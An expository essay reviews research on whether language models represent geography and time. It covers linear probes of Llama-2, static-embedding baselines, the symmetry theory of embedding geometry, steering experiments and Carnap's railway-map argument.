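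But this transcript, or articles quoting it, may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. This is a reasonable concern because Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that the model could give the exact level of the S&P 500 share index for some dates before October 2023, when its training data ended. A high score on old transcripts could therefore come from recognising remembered passages or from an ability to work out what unfamiliar ones are about.

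The scores for individual companies could also partly reflect guessing. A model that answered "Apple" for every call about consumer electronics would get all of Apple's calls right. Treutlein and colleagues checked for this in the city experiment by measuring how often their models gave the same answer for the other codes. A similar check on company names would show whether GPT-4o was using the clues or favoring famous companies.

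Other researchers found that masking can hide which company a text is about. An abstract by William Mullins for a talk at the Universidad de Chile describes *entity neutering*, the masking method that Lopez-Lira and colleagues used. One model repeatedly masks and paraphrases a text until another model can no longer recognise the company. Afterwards, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies in more than 500,000 financial news articles no better than chance. The procedure more or less guarantees a low score, since it keeps removing clues until a model fails. Still, GPT-4o recognised companies in earnings calls after the same kind of masking. This may be because calls are usually longer than news articles and leave more clues to combine.

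A cleaner way to deal with memory is to use documents from after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have read about the events that followed. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this, though it tested forecasts and not whether a model could name the company. GPT-4o-mini estimated from earnings calls how likely each company was to have its credit rating downgraded. Its estimates predicted downgrades over the following year better when they were based on the original transcripts than on masked ones.

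Wu and colleagues suggest that a company's identity changes what a statement implies. A struggling retailer that lays off 10,000 people may be heading for bankruptcy, while a profitable technology company that does the same may just be cutting costs. When they kept only one kind of detail at a time, the names of companies and executives preserved more of the original estimates than place names did, and so did the numbers. This supports the idea that knowing who a text is about helps predict what happens next, though some of the benefit came from the numbers.

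Another control is to vary the background documents a model can use. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) masked personal details in European Court of Human Rights rulings, Wikipedia biographies and artificial clinical notes, then had language models fill in the gaps with four levels of help. At the first level, the models had no background documents. The second gave them general material such as legal summaries, the third added the original versions of the other masked documents, and the fourth added the original of the document being restored. Success at the fourth level may just be copying, but success at the second or third requires the system to connect information from different texts.

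The system recovered as many as 80% of the masked details, and did better with more background. For the court rulings, a search of the general material alone returned documents that contained 64.5% of the missing details, so much of what the masking hid was available in other texts about the same cases. This is better evidence about the texts than about what a text-only model learns, because the system could look things up. Only the lowest level of background tests the model without a database, and even there it may have read the public rulings or biographies in training. The clinical notes are a better control for memory, since they describe simulated patients. The aim was to reveal private individuals, so the results don't show how well a model would identify a court or a government agency.

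A simple test for countries and institutions would be to change one clue in a masked passage and see whether the model's answer changes. Suppose the passage about Japan said that car exports were small instead of large. If the probability of small exports is 1 minus the table's figure for large exports, the probability of Japan falls from 78% to about 40%, while that of Sweden rises from 20% to about 59%. A model that weighs the clues should then switch to Sweden, while one that only recognises the original article will probably still answer Japan.

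## How does predicting words produce a map of places?

A model can name the country a passage describes without representing where that country is. But the same text can also yield a map, even without a neural network. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered the rough positions of 50 large American cities by counting words in newspapers.

Louwerse and Zwaan took samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph. They used latent semantic analysis to compress each newspaper's table of counts to 300 numbers per word. Words that appear in similar paragraphs get similar numbers, even if they never appear in the same one. They then compared the numbers for every pair of cities and drew a map using *multidimensional scaling*,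 which places similar items close together on a plane.

The maps were crude. They correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*, so even the best accounted for only about 28% of the variation in the cities' positions. Students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet scored 0.56 on this measure, but their maps were much more accurate than the newspaper maps when latitude and longitude were measured separately.

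American news stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville could have seemed close only because both appear next to "Tennessee". Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other. The correlation was 0.32, which shared state names can't explain. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that *The Lord of the Rings* also encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth.

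### Why neighbouring cities share words

Word counts can link two places directly, because writers mention them together, or indirectly, because their names appear near the same words. An article about a flood on the Mississippi may mention both Memphis and New Orleans. Two towns in Arizona that no article mentions together may still both appear near "desert" and "border".

Predicting words can produce a map of places because location affects what people write. *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) found that Twitter users mention a place most often in a core area around it, and less often the farther they are outside that core. Ordinary words also vary with location. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), the embeddings of eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those of western place names were closer to the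 names of American universities. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared the words that accompany city names on Wikipedia and found that the overlap between two cities correlated strongly with the distance between them. But the researchers first averaged the distances over groups of city pairs, which hides much of the scatter.

Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, tested how much direct mentions matter. They invented maps of 20 cities and generated texts of 10,000 short statements, such as "A north_of B". When the texts paired nearby cities more often than distant ones, four standard methods produced maps that correlated above 0.7 with the true ones in 21 of 24 cases. When every pair appeared equally often, only two cases passed 0.7.

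The second set of texts still gave the direction or rough distance between every two cities, but these methods largely ignore word order. For every "A north_of B" there was also a "B south_of A", so both cities appeared once with "north_of" and once with "south_of", and the counts couldn't show which city was farther north. Avery and colleagues recovered the maps from the same texts with a different model, which stores whole statements and compares them when given a word. A language model also uses word order, so it can learn from statements about direction that simple counts can't use.

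### Four seasons on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how word counts become geometry. They start with a measure of association between two words:

M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / ½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of the two words, P₁₂ is how often they appear near each other, and P₁P₂ is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 when the words appear near each other as often as they would by chance, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. It always lies between −2 and 2.

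For the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, the table of associations has 625 million entries. Training a static embedding such as Word2Vec approximately compresses this table by replacing each word's row with a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that multiplying two words' lists item by item and adding up the results comes as close as possible to the two words' association.

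A table of the four seasons is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the association is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. By the formula, neighbouring seasons appear together 22% more often than they would by chance, and opposite seasons 46% less often.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
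| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

The best compression uses the table's *eigenvectors*, which are lists of numbers that keep their proportions when the table multiplies them. The factor by which each list is scaled is its *eigenvalue*. For example, the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives winter 1 and summer −1. Winter's row multiplied by this list is 1 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−1) = 1.6, and spring's is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The whole result is (1.6, 0, −1.6, 0), which is the original list times 1.6, so the eigenvalue is 1.6.

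The list (0, 1, 0, −1) also has an eigenvalue of 1.6. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0.8, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.

Each eigenvector gives one direction in the embedding. Once the eigenvector is scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, a season's coordinate in that direction is its entry times the square root of the eigenvalue. In the two leading directions, winter is at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89), so the seasons lie on a circle in the order of the year. All four have the same coordinate in the direction with eigenvalue 0.8, so it doesn't separate them, and their coordinates in the direction with eigenvalue 0 are all 0.

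Other figures can produce the same circle. Any table in which association depends only on the number of seasons between two words has the same four eigenvectors. The two that form the circle have a larger eigenvalue than the alternating one, (1, −1, 1, −1), whenever neighbouring seasons associate more strongly than opposite ones.

### From waves to positions

Over the year, the entries 1, 0, −1, 0 trace a cosine wave and 0, 1, 0, −1 trace a sine wave. Karkada and colleagues prove that an embedding's directions are always waves when the items are evenly spaced around a cycle and their association depends only on their separation. The association between months falls roughly exponentially with their separation, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two directions therefore form a circle, and faster waves bend it into a saddle.

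Historical years lie on a line with two ends. The slowest wave rises along most of that line, so a year's coordinate in this direction alone gives its approximate date. A linear probe can add faster waves to straighten the curve. Karkada and colleagues use this to explain why other researchers could read dates and coordinates from language models' hidden states with linear probes. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found chronological and spatial order in commercial text embeddings with a simpler method, measuring how far each item lies along an axis between a few examples.

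Karkada and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the best probe's squared error for evenly spaced items. Halving this limit takes twice as many directions for items on a line, and about four times as many for items on a two-dimensional map. The theorem shows that a good probe exists, but fitting one to a few examples may not find it. When the researchers fitted a probe to 60 of the years, its error on those years fell to almost nothing at 60 directions, while its error on other years peaked. A standard correction to the fitting removed the peak.

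Their evidence on places comes from the 48 contiguous American states. They calculated what the main directions would look like if the association between two states fell exponentially with the distance between their centres. The results resembled the directions in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, the leading patterns varied slowly across the map. The evidence is only qualitative because they chose the two constants in the calculation by eye. For Gemma, they also left out the first direction, which mainly picked out states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia.

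### Removing the links between months

If the circle of months came only from passages that mention two months together, it should disappear without those passages. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the association between all months to 0 in the table and leaving every other entry unchanged. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but deleting the sentences would have been a somewhat harsher test, because it would also have removed some pairings between months and other words.

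In an embedding with 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Multiplying the months' lists together closely reproduced the associations that the researchers had removed.

The information survived because the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a hidden variable and suppose each word is most common at a particular time of year and becomes rarer further from it. Averaged over the year, the association between any two such words depends only on how far apart in the year they peak. So the assumption behind the waves follows from a simpler one, that the seasons influence what people write.

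The same thing happens in the four-season example if we set all 16 associations in the table to 0, then add "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", giving each the associations its season had. "Winter" then has an association of 1 with "ski", 0.2 with "blossom" and "harvest", and −0.6 with "beach". The two leading directions of the eight-word table still put the seasons on a circle in the right order, at about two-thirds of the original radius.

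Removing entries does less damage when there are more seasonal words. The 12 months account for 144 entries, whereas 1,000 seasonal words account for a million that follow the same pattern. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, but the number of removed entries stays the same.

Karkada and colleagues confirmed that the information comes from the other words. They could recover the circle from a table of only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, but not when the table used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead. They used the known order of the months to help pick the seasonal words, but the test with the full vocabulary needed no such selection.

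This also explains why the standard methods failed on Avery and colleagues' invented cities. Those texts contained only city names and words such as "north_of", so once every pair was equally common, the methods had no shared vocabulary from which to recover the map, whereas text about real cities has plenty. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the same argument applies to geography, although they ran the removal test on months, not places.

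### Chords and stars

Moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the associations between them roughly unchanged. A change of this kind is called a *symmetry*, and the symmetries of a set of words form a mathematical group. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from shifts along a line or around a cycle to many other groups. They prove that the symmetry determines which patterns the embedding is built from, and the text determines how strong each pattern is. For a cycle, the patterns are the waves described above.

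They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Here, the symmetries consist of moving all the chords up or down by the same interval and turning the intervals upside down. A table that obeyed these symmetries exactly accounted for 82% of the variation in the real associations. The leading directions arranged the chords around the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how musical keys are related. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

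For stars and constellations, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. If association depends only on the angle between two objects, the simplest patterns are their three coordinates on a sphere. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found such a sphere in the hidden states of large language models. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the pair's released data for one of these models, Mistral Large 2. The similarity to the true positions averaged 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. Word counts from four stargazing guides gave a weaker match of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when shuffled.

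The result from the guides is weakened by how the researchers chose them. They picked them from 24 astronomy books because their word associations tracked real positions in the sky at the 5% significance level, which about one book in 24 would do by chance. Still, a sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large showed almost no relation to the sky, probably because names of stars and constellations mostly have other meanings there. Text organised by position can therefore be more useful than a much larger amount of other text.

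Cities also lie on a sphere, so this result suits a world map better than a theory of flat grids does. Storan and colleagues didn't test the theory on cities. If it held exactly for cities, a linear probe could read the sine of latitude from the three simplest patterns. The probe couldn't read longitude exactly, because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific.

### Where real place names depart from the theory

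Distant places can also be related. Lisbon and Luanda, thousands of kilometres apart, share a language and a colonial history. Li, Sen and Hecht (2014), in *Leveraging Advances in Natural Language Processing to Better Understand Tobler's First Law*, used the text, links and categories of articles in 20 language editions of Wikipedia to measure how related pairs of places are. Places less than 50 kilometres apart were on average at the 93rd percentile of relatedness, and those about 1,000 kilometres apart were at the 70th.

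Relatedness stopped falling steadily beyond 850 kilometres in the Czech and Catalan editions and beyond 2,300 kilometres in the Japanese one. In Western European languages it rose again around 5,000 kilometres, which Li and colleagues attribute to the many ties between Western Europe and the American East Coast. The theory therefore works better within a region than across the whole world.

Places are also unevenly spaced, so the exact formulas for waves don't apply to them, and Karkada and colleagues had to calculate the directions for the American states numerically. Some periods and places are written about far more than others. The world wars put visible kinks in the curve of years because Wikipedia has so many articles about them, and a capital or a battlefield might distort a map in the same way.

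Words with two meanings cause a different problem. "Phoenix" is a mythical bird as well as a city, and in a static embedding the verb "may" pulls "May" away from the other months. When the researchers gave Gemma context with the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded in later layers.

The mathematics also assumes that the table of associations has no negative eigenvalues, but the table from Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Most of the predictions still hold under a weaker assumption. The shapes and relative sizes of the waves match the data, although their absolute sizes usually don't. The proofs cover only static embeddings, so the agreement with Gemma and Mistral is an experimental finding that the proofs don't guarantee.

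Even a perfect fit would not show which way is north if the associations depend only on distance, because rotating or reflecting the whole map keeps every distance the same. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method could not distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed, and *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) adds that the method also could not tell latitude from longitude. Louwerse and Zwaan needed the cities' real coordinates to work out the directions.

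## Do the maps and timelines decoded from models show knowledge of the world?

Word counts don't determine the directions on a map, but a researcher can fit a linear probe using the real coordinates of some places and then use it to predict the positions of others. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with Meta's text-only Llama-2 models and produced a recognisable map of the world. They took the result as evidence that language models learn more than a huge collection of superficial statistics and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

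Their data were names with known positions in space or time. The two largest sets contained 39,585 places around the world, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea, and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Others covered places in the United States and New York City, works of entertainment, and newspaper headlines. They ran each name through Llama-2, recorded the hidden state at its last token, and fitted the probe by *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights *W* that minimise

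‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

Each row of *A* is the hidden state for one name, and the matching row of *Y* is its latitude and longitude, or its date. The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Memorising is a risk because a hidden state in these models contains between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, each with its own weight.

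The probes predicted the coordinates of places left out of the fitting with an R² of 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 for the largest. For the year of death of people left out of the fitting, R² was 0.79 and 0.84. Using a small neural network as the probe improved the results only slightly, so a linear formula captures most of the information. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the model retrieves information about a place's location whenever it reads the name. The probes did much worse on places within New York City, with an R² of 0.22 to 0.36, probably because few people write about the city's individual schools and bridges.

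*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) was an earlier and less successful attempt, which probed three kinds of language model (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) for the positions of 3,527 cities. The average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, and the models did not do significantly better than Word2Vec, a static embedding. Probes could tell whether two countries share a border with 81% to 87% accuracy, compared with about 50% for shuffled answers, so a model can pass a test of local relations even when its overall map is poor.

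Gurnee and Tegmark attribute Liétard and colleagues' result to the small size of the models tested, the largest of which had about 345 million parameters, roughly 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2. This is plausible, since the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones. The amount of training text may also have mattered. By Liétard and colleagues' figures, Word2Vec learned from 150 billion words and BERT from 3.3 billion. The result is therefore poor evidence that language models in general are no better than static embeddings, but it does show that a static embedding is a serious baseline, which Gurnee and Tegmark did not try on their own data.

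### When the probe supplies the geography

Suppose a model's hidden state for a place records only which country the place is in, using one number per country that is 1 for that country and 0 for all others. A probe could predict latitude by giving Portugal's number a weight of 39.5 and Finland's a weight of 62. It would put Lisbon, Porto and Faro all at 39.5° north. Latitudes and longitudes predicted this way would look like a map of the world when plotted, but the geography would have come from the coordinates that researchers used to fit the probe.

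Gurnee and Tegmark describe this problem themselves, and it is a large one because such a map would get an excellent score. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz of Florida Atlantic University calculated that guessing the average position of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on Gurnee and Tegmark's data, higher than for any Llama-2 model. Guessing the average year of death for each person's century gives an R² that rounds to 1. A score of 0.9 therefore shows that a probe can usually tell roughly which country a place is in, but not necessarily anything finer.

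To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a target's true location than it put the target itself, which would be 50% for random guessing. For the largest model, the share was 7% in the ordinary test and 16% when the target's country was left out. The probe generally got the missing country's position relative to other places right and its absolute position wrong. They call this weak evidence that the model represents position, because the result could also come from the model having categories larger than countries. For example, a probe that used Sweden and Norway to learn where Scandinavian places are would put Danish towns in roughly the right area without having been fitted on any of them.

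### Static embeddings on the same names

Barenholtz reran the test with the same names and the same kind of probe, but replaced Llama-2's hidden states with static embeddings, averaging the embeddings of the words in each name. Depending on the embedding, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. No neural network had processed the names, so fixed word associations were enough to recover this much of the map.

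Llama-2 does considerably better, and the improvement comes mostly from processing in its layers, more than from getting names in several pieces. Averaging its input embeddings over all of a name's tokens, before any layer has processed them, gave only 0.52 to 0.60. Even so, much of what the probe reads in the layers overlaps with the static embeddings. Barenholtz estimated the part of Llama-2's hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the static embeddings, which was a third or less of the variation. Removing that part cut R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size changed almost nothing.

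Among other things, the layers may work out which place a name refers to. In a static embedding, the entry for "Memphis" mixes the city in Tennessee with the ancient capital of Egypt. Barenholtz therefore also tested static *entity vectors*, which give each Wikipedia article its own list of numbers, so the two cities have separate entries. The numbers are computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on names that have an entity vector (89% of the places and 63% of the people), which are somewhat easier for every method.

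| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors' R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's on year of death. On places, their R² matches that of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller text-only model, but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can offset many good predictions. Pythia apparently puts most places closer to their true positions than the vectors do, and a few very far away. How well word associations seem to do therefore depends on the score used. Even Llama-2 has a median error of 758 kilometres,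 which is more than the length of Portugal.

The entity vectors had an advantage over Llama-2 because Wikipedia's editors had already decided which Memphis each link pointed to. Llama-2 had only the name and had to identify the place itself. The vectors also came from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as an existence proof, not a fair competitor. They show that fixed word associations can reproduce most of the probe's success once someone has supplied the right referent.

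### Within countries and across continents

A map should also show which of two towns in the same country is farther north. Barenholtz tested this by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlating the remainders. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For GloVe, one of the static embeddings, it was 0.06 and 0.05. Within a given century, the predictions from every method ordered people by year of death very weakly at best. Llama-2's map became more accurate when he replaced each prediction with the average prediction for its country, which removed all detail within countries.

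The probe causes part of this failure. Only about 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so predicting it correctly barely improves the fit of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what the static embeddings could predict.

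This is better evidence for a map than the headline scores. It means that Llama-2 has a fair amount of detail about where places are within their countries, and a linear formula can't get most of that detail from averaged word vectors. *World Properties without World Models* says that every representation orders places poorly within countries, which is true of the original probe but understates what the model contains. But the detail could consist of smaller categories, such as provinces. The same procedure made almost no difference for dates, raising the correlation within centuries from 0.12 to 0.13.

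Leaving out whole continents made the results much worse. Every method did worse than guessing the average position, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude for Llama-2-7B. Its median error in longitude for Oceania was 148 degrees. Sydney is at 151° east, so an error of that size to the west would put it at almost the same longitude as London. The language and institutions Australia shares with Britain might explain such a mistake, though the figures don't show what caused it.

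This is a hard test for a linear probe. If the Americas are left out, the probe is fitted to almost nothing west of the Azores and has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes in its training data. If hidden states arrange places along curved waves, as Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests, a linear formula fitted to one part of the curve can fail on another even when the model represents the whole layout. The failure shows that the probe did not find coordinates that work everywhere, but it is weaker evidence that the model has none. Leaving out a single country is an easier test because the training data still include its neighbours.

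Work on commercial text embeddings points to the same conclusion. Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each day's world news from May 2020 to October 2025. They could sort days between their example dates, but an axis built from one period did not reliably order days outside that period. They suggest that the axis follows changes in news topics rather than time in general.

Their geographic results are harder to interpret. Cities ordered from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true order, even though longitude jumps from +180° to −180° in the Pacific. This doesn't show that the embeddings represent longitude as a circle, though they might, because Feuerstein and colleagues divided the world into three stretches and tested each separately. They also gave the model each city's name and country, and didn't compare the results with a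 static embedding.

### Word associations can be facts about places

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding cannot by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He does not claim that language models lack such a representation. The largest model he tested, Llama-2-7B, is small and old by current standards.

His conclusion seems right, but it can be taken too far, because word associations can reflect facts about the world. A static embedding that puts Portuguese cities close together has captured something true about them. Static embeddings have therefore learned some of the world's structure, and Llama-2 has learned more.

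The static baseline does undermine the inference from a good probe score to a claim about how the model works. A railway timetable contains enough information to draw a rough map, since journeys between distant towns usually take longer, but a clerk could read out departure times from it without drawing or needing a map. Similarly, a probe can find locations in a hidden state that the model never uses as locations.

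Similar caution applies to other properties that researchers decode from models. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors could also separate sentences describing pain from closely matched sentences that didn't. When one sentence of each kind was picked at random, the one describing pain scored higher 85% to 88% of the time. Few people would conclude from this that word vectors, which are lists of word associations, represent pain in any richer sense than a dictionary does.

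### Changing the date inside the model

Interventions can show whether a model uses what a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts about when a song, film or book was written, ending in "19" so that the model had to supply the decade. They then set one such "time neuron" to a range of values, which changed the most likely decade in all three examples.

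They also set two "space neurons" to zero and looked for the words that the model then predicted much worse. For one neuron, the ten worst cases were all about climate, such as the classification of a tropical savanna. For the other, most were mentions of Europe. These neurons clearly affect predictions that depend on location. But a neuron that responds to tropical vocabulary would produce the climate result without representing latitude, and the ten worst cases are little evidence of what happens in a typical one.

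*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a more systematic experiment. Its method searches for the functions of date or position that are easiest to read from the hidden states, rather than for the date or latitude itself as an ordinary probe does, and uses them to reconstruct the shape in which the model arranges its examples. In Llama-2-7B, the release dates of songs, films and books lay along a curve, and places in the United States lay on a curved sheet. One function of location was easier to read than either latitude or longitude. When Modell rotated the functions to make them easier to interpret, many of them each picked out a single US state. This suggests that the model may represent geography partly as a set of regions, though these fit together into a continuous surface.

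Modell then used the curve of dates to change the model's answers. For 1,400 works, he added numbers corresponding to a target year to the hidden state at the end of the title, and measured the probability that Llama-2 would give a release date within two years of the target. The interventions worked best at layers 8 and 14, lost most of their effect after layer 15, and had none from layer 20 on. Except when the target was in the 1950s, the model still answered with a year about as often as before, so the interventions weren't simply disrupting it. This is good evidence that the model uses the date information in its early and middle layers. Modell did not try similar interventions on the map of places.

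Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found an even closer match between internal shape and behaviour in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the hidden states for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then drew a second curve through the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and repeated the process for months, letters and ages. Distances along the two curves correlated at between 0.89 and 0.999. Straight-line distances between hidden states gave lower correlations in every case, down to 0.36.

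They also moved the hidden state from one answer to another. Following the curve from Monday to Thursday made the model's answer pass through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Following a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes shifted it to unrelated words. Similarly, if a model has a usable map, moving the hidden state for Lisbon across it towards Warsaw should make the model's answers about the city's country go from Portugal to Spain, France, Germany and Poland.

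Success with days of the week doesn't guarantee success with countries, because people often write the days in order, but no standard list gives the positions of towns. An intervention also shows only that the model uses a representation, and a model could use word associations too. An intervention is therefore most informative when the size or order of the resulting changes matches the real layout of the world and simple associations predict something else.

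### Distances that fit a single map

Another test is whether a model's answers about distance agree with each other. A hundred cities have 4,950 distances between them, but 200 coordinates determine them all. A model that memorised each distance separately would make unrelated errors, which no single map could explain. A researcher could fit a map to half of the model's answers and see how well it predicts the other half, including the mistakes. If the model places Ankara where Istanbul is, the distances it gives from Ankara to other cities should be close to the real distances from Istanbul. The coded-city experiment came close to this kind of test, since its models estimated distances to cities missing from their fine-tuning examples.

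Consistent answers would show that the model uses something like a map. They wouldn't show that the map came from anything richer than co-occurrence statistics, because any fixed set of points has consistent distances. To test for a richer source, Barenholtz recommends items whose described location conflicts with what their names and neighbours suggest. For example, a text might describe an invented town called Nueva Sevilla in the far north of Norway. Averaged word vectors for the name would place it closer to Spain, while a model that had used the description should place it near the Arctic Circle and predict dark winters.

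### Imaginary rooms in eight languages

Invented layouts also have the advantage that a model can't have learned them in training. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on computer-generated household scenes described in eight languages. The easiest questions were about facts concerning single objects. Harder ones were about how directions would change from another viewpoint, or what the scene would be like after someone had moved things.

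Every model that could answer the basic questions reasonably well did less than half as well on the questions about viewpoint, in every language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, fell from about 89% to 23% in English. Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language. These speakers, who could not take notes, got none of the viewpoint questions right, while GPT-4o averaged 29%. People can imagine a room from another side, so failing these questions is not good evidence that a person or a model lacks a spatial representation.

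Pan and colleagues suggest that text overloads working memory, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for the models. If it were, writing out their reasoning should have helped them. Doing so raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score by 32 percentage points but lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, by 16.

The comparison between languages is more informative, because the rooms stay the same and only the words change. A model that built a picture of the room from the description should do about equally well in any language it reads fluently. On one type of yes-or-no question about rotation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% in English and between 0% and 3% in most other languages. The model had probably learned a pattern in the English wording that let it answer correctly without picturing the room.

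## Can a pattern of relations alone fix what a name refers to?

Pan and colleagues changed the words describing a room without changing the room. Suppose an editor did this to an entire library, consistently swapping every token for another, so that "Portugal" becomes "Finland", "Finland" becomes "teapot", and "borders" becomes "seldom". A language model trained from random parameters would learn just as much from the result as from the original, though a person would find it unreadable.

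This is because the model receives each token as an arbitrary number, and the training software chooses every token's starting embedding at random in the same way. If π is the swap, then

P(*M* | library) = P(π(*M*) | π(library))

The left side is the probability that training on the original library produces the model *M*. The right side is the probability that training on the swapped library produces π(*M*), which is identical to *M* except that its tokens are swapped, so it predicts "Finland" wherever *M* would predict "Portugal".

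A text-only model receives words as numbers, so their look and sound give it no clue to what they refer to. A person might guess from the sound of "cuckoo" that it names a bird, but the model can't. Even a sentence about spelling, such as "Portugal has eight letters", only relates some tokens to others. Whatever the model learns about referents must therefore come from relations among tokens, meaning which ones occur together, how often and in what order.

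This doesn't show that the model can't learn referents. If English speakers had made the same swap centuries ago, they would have written the swapped library themselves, and "Finland" would refer to Portugal in it. A learner that relied on relations would be right to treat the two libraries alike.

### A railway map without names

In 1928, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that relations can do much to fix what a name refers to. The *Aufbau* supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap quotes an example from his book *The Logical Structure of the World*. A map of the Eurasian railways shows the stations and the lines between them, but no names or true distances. Someone who can inspect the actual railways has to work out which dot on the map is which station.

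She starts with the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty, with eight lines each. For each junction, she counts the stations on every line before the next junction, and hardly any junctions will share the same eight numbers. If some do, she compares how many lines meet at the neighbouring junctions and whether those junctions connect directly to each other.

Two stations might still match after someone has surveyed the whole network. Carnap would then bring in other relations, such as those involving population and history. He concluded that if two places matched in every relation known to science, science could not distinguish them. A person could be in one place and not the other, but Carnap called this difference subjective, because someone just like them in the other place would also say "I am here and not there".

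As Pincock explains in *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World*, Carnap wanted to show how scientific knowledge could be objective even though it starts from each person's private experience. He answered that science describes structure, so he wanted to pick out every scientific object by its formal relations to other objects, without pointing to it.

### Borders in code

The same method works on countries. Suppose a library contains only five statements: X17 borders X4, X4 borders X52, X52 borders X8, X52 borders X31, and X8 borders X31. The editor made them from the borders Portugal–Spain, Spain–France, France–Belgium, France–Germany and Belgium–Germany, and ignored all other countries.

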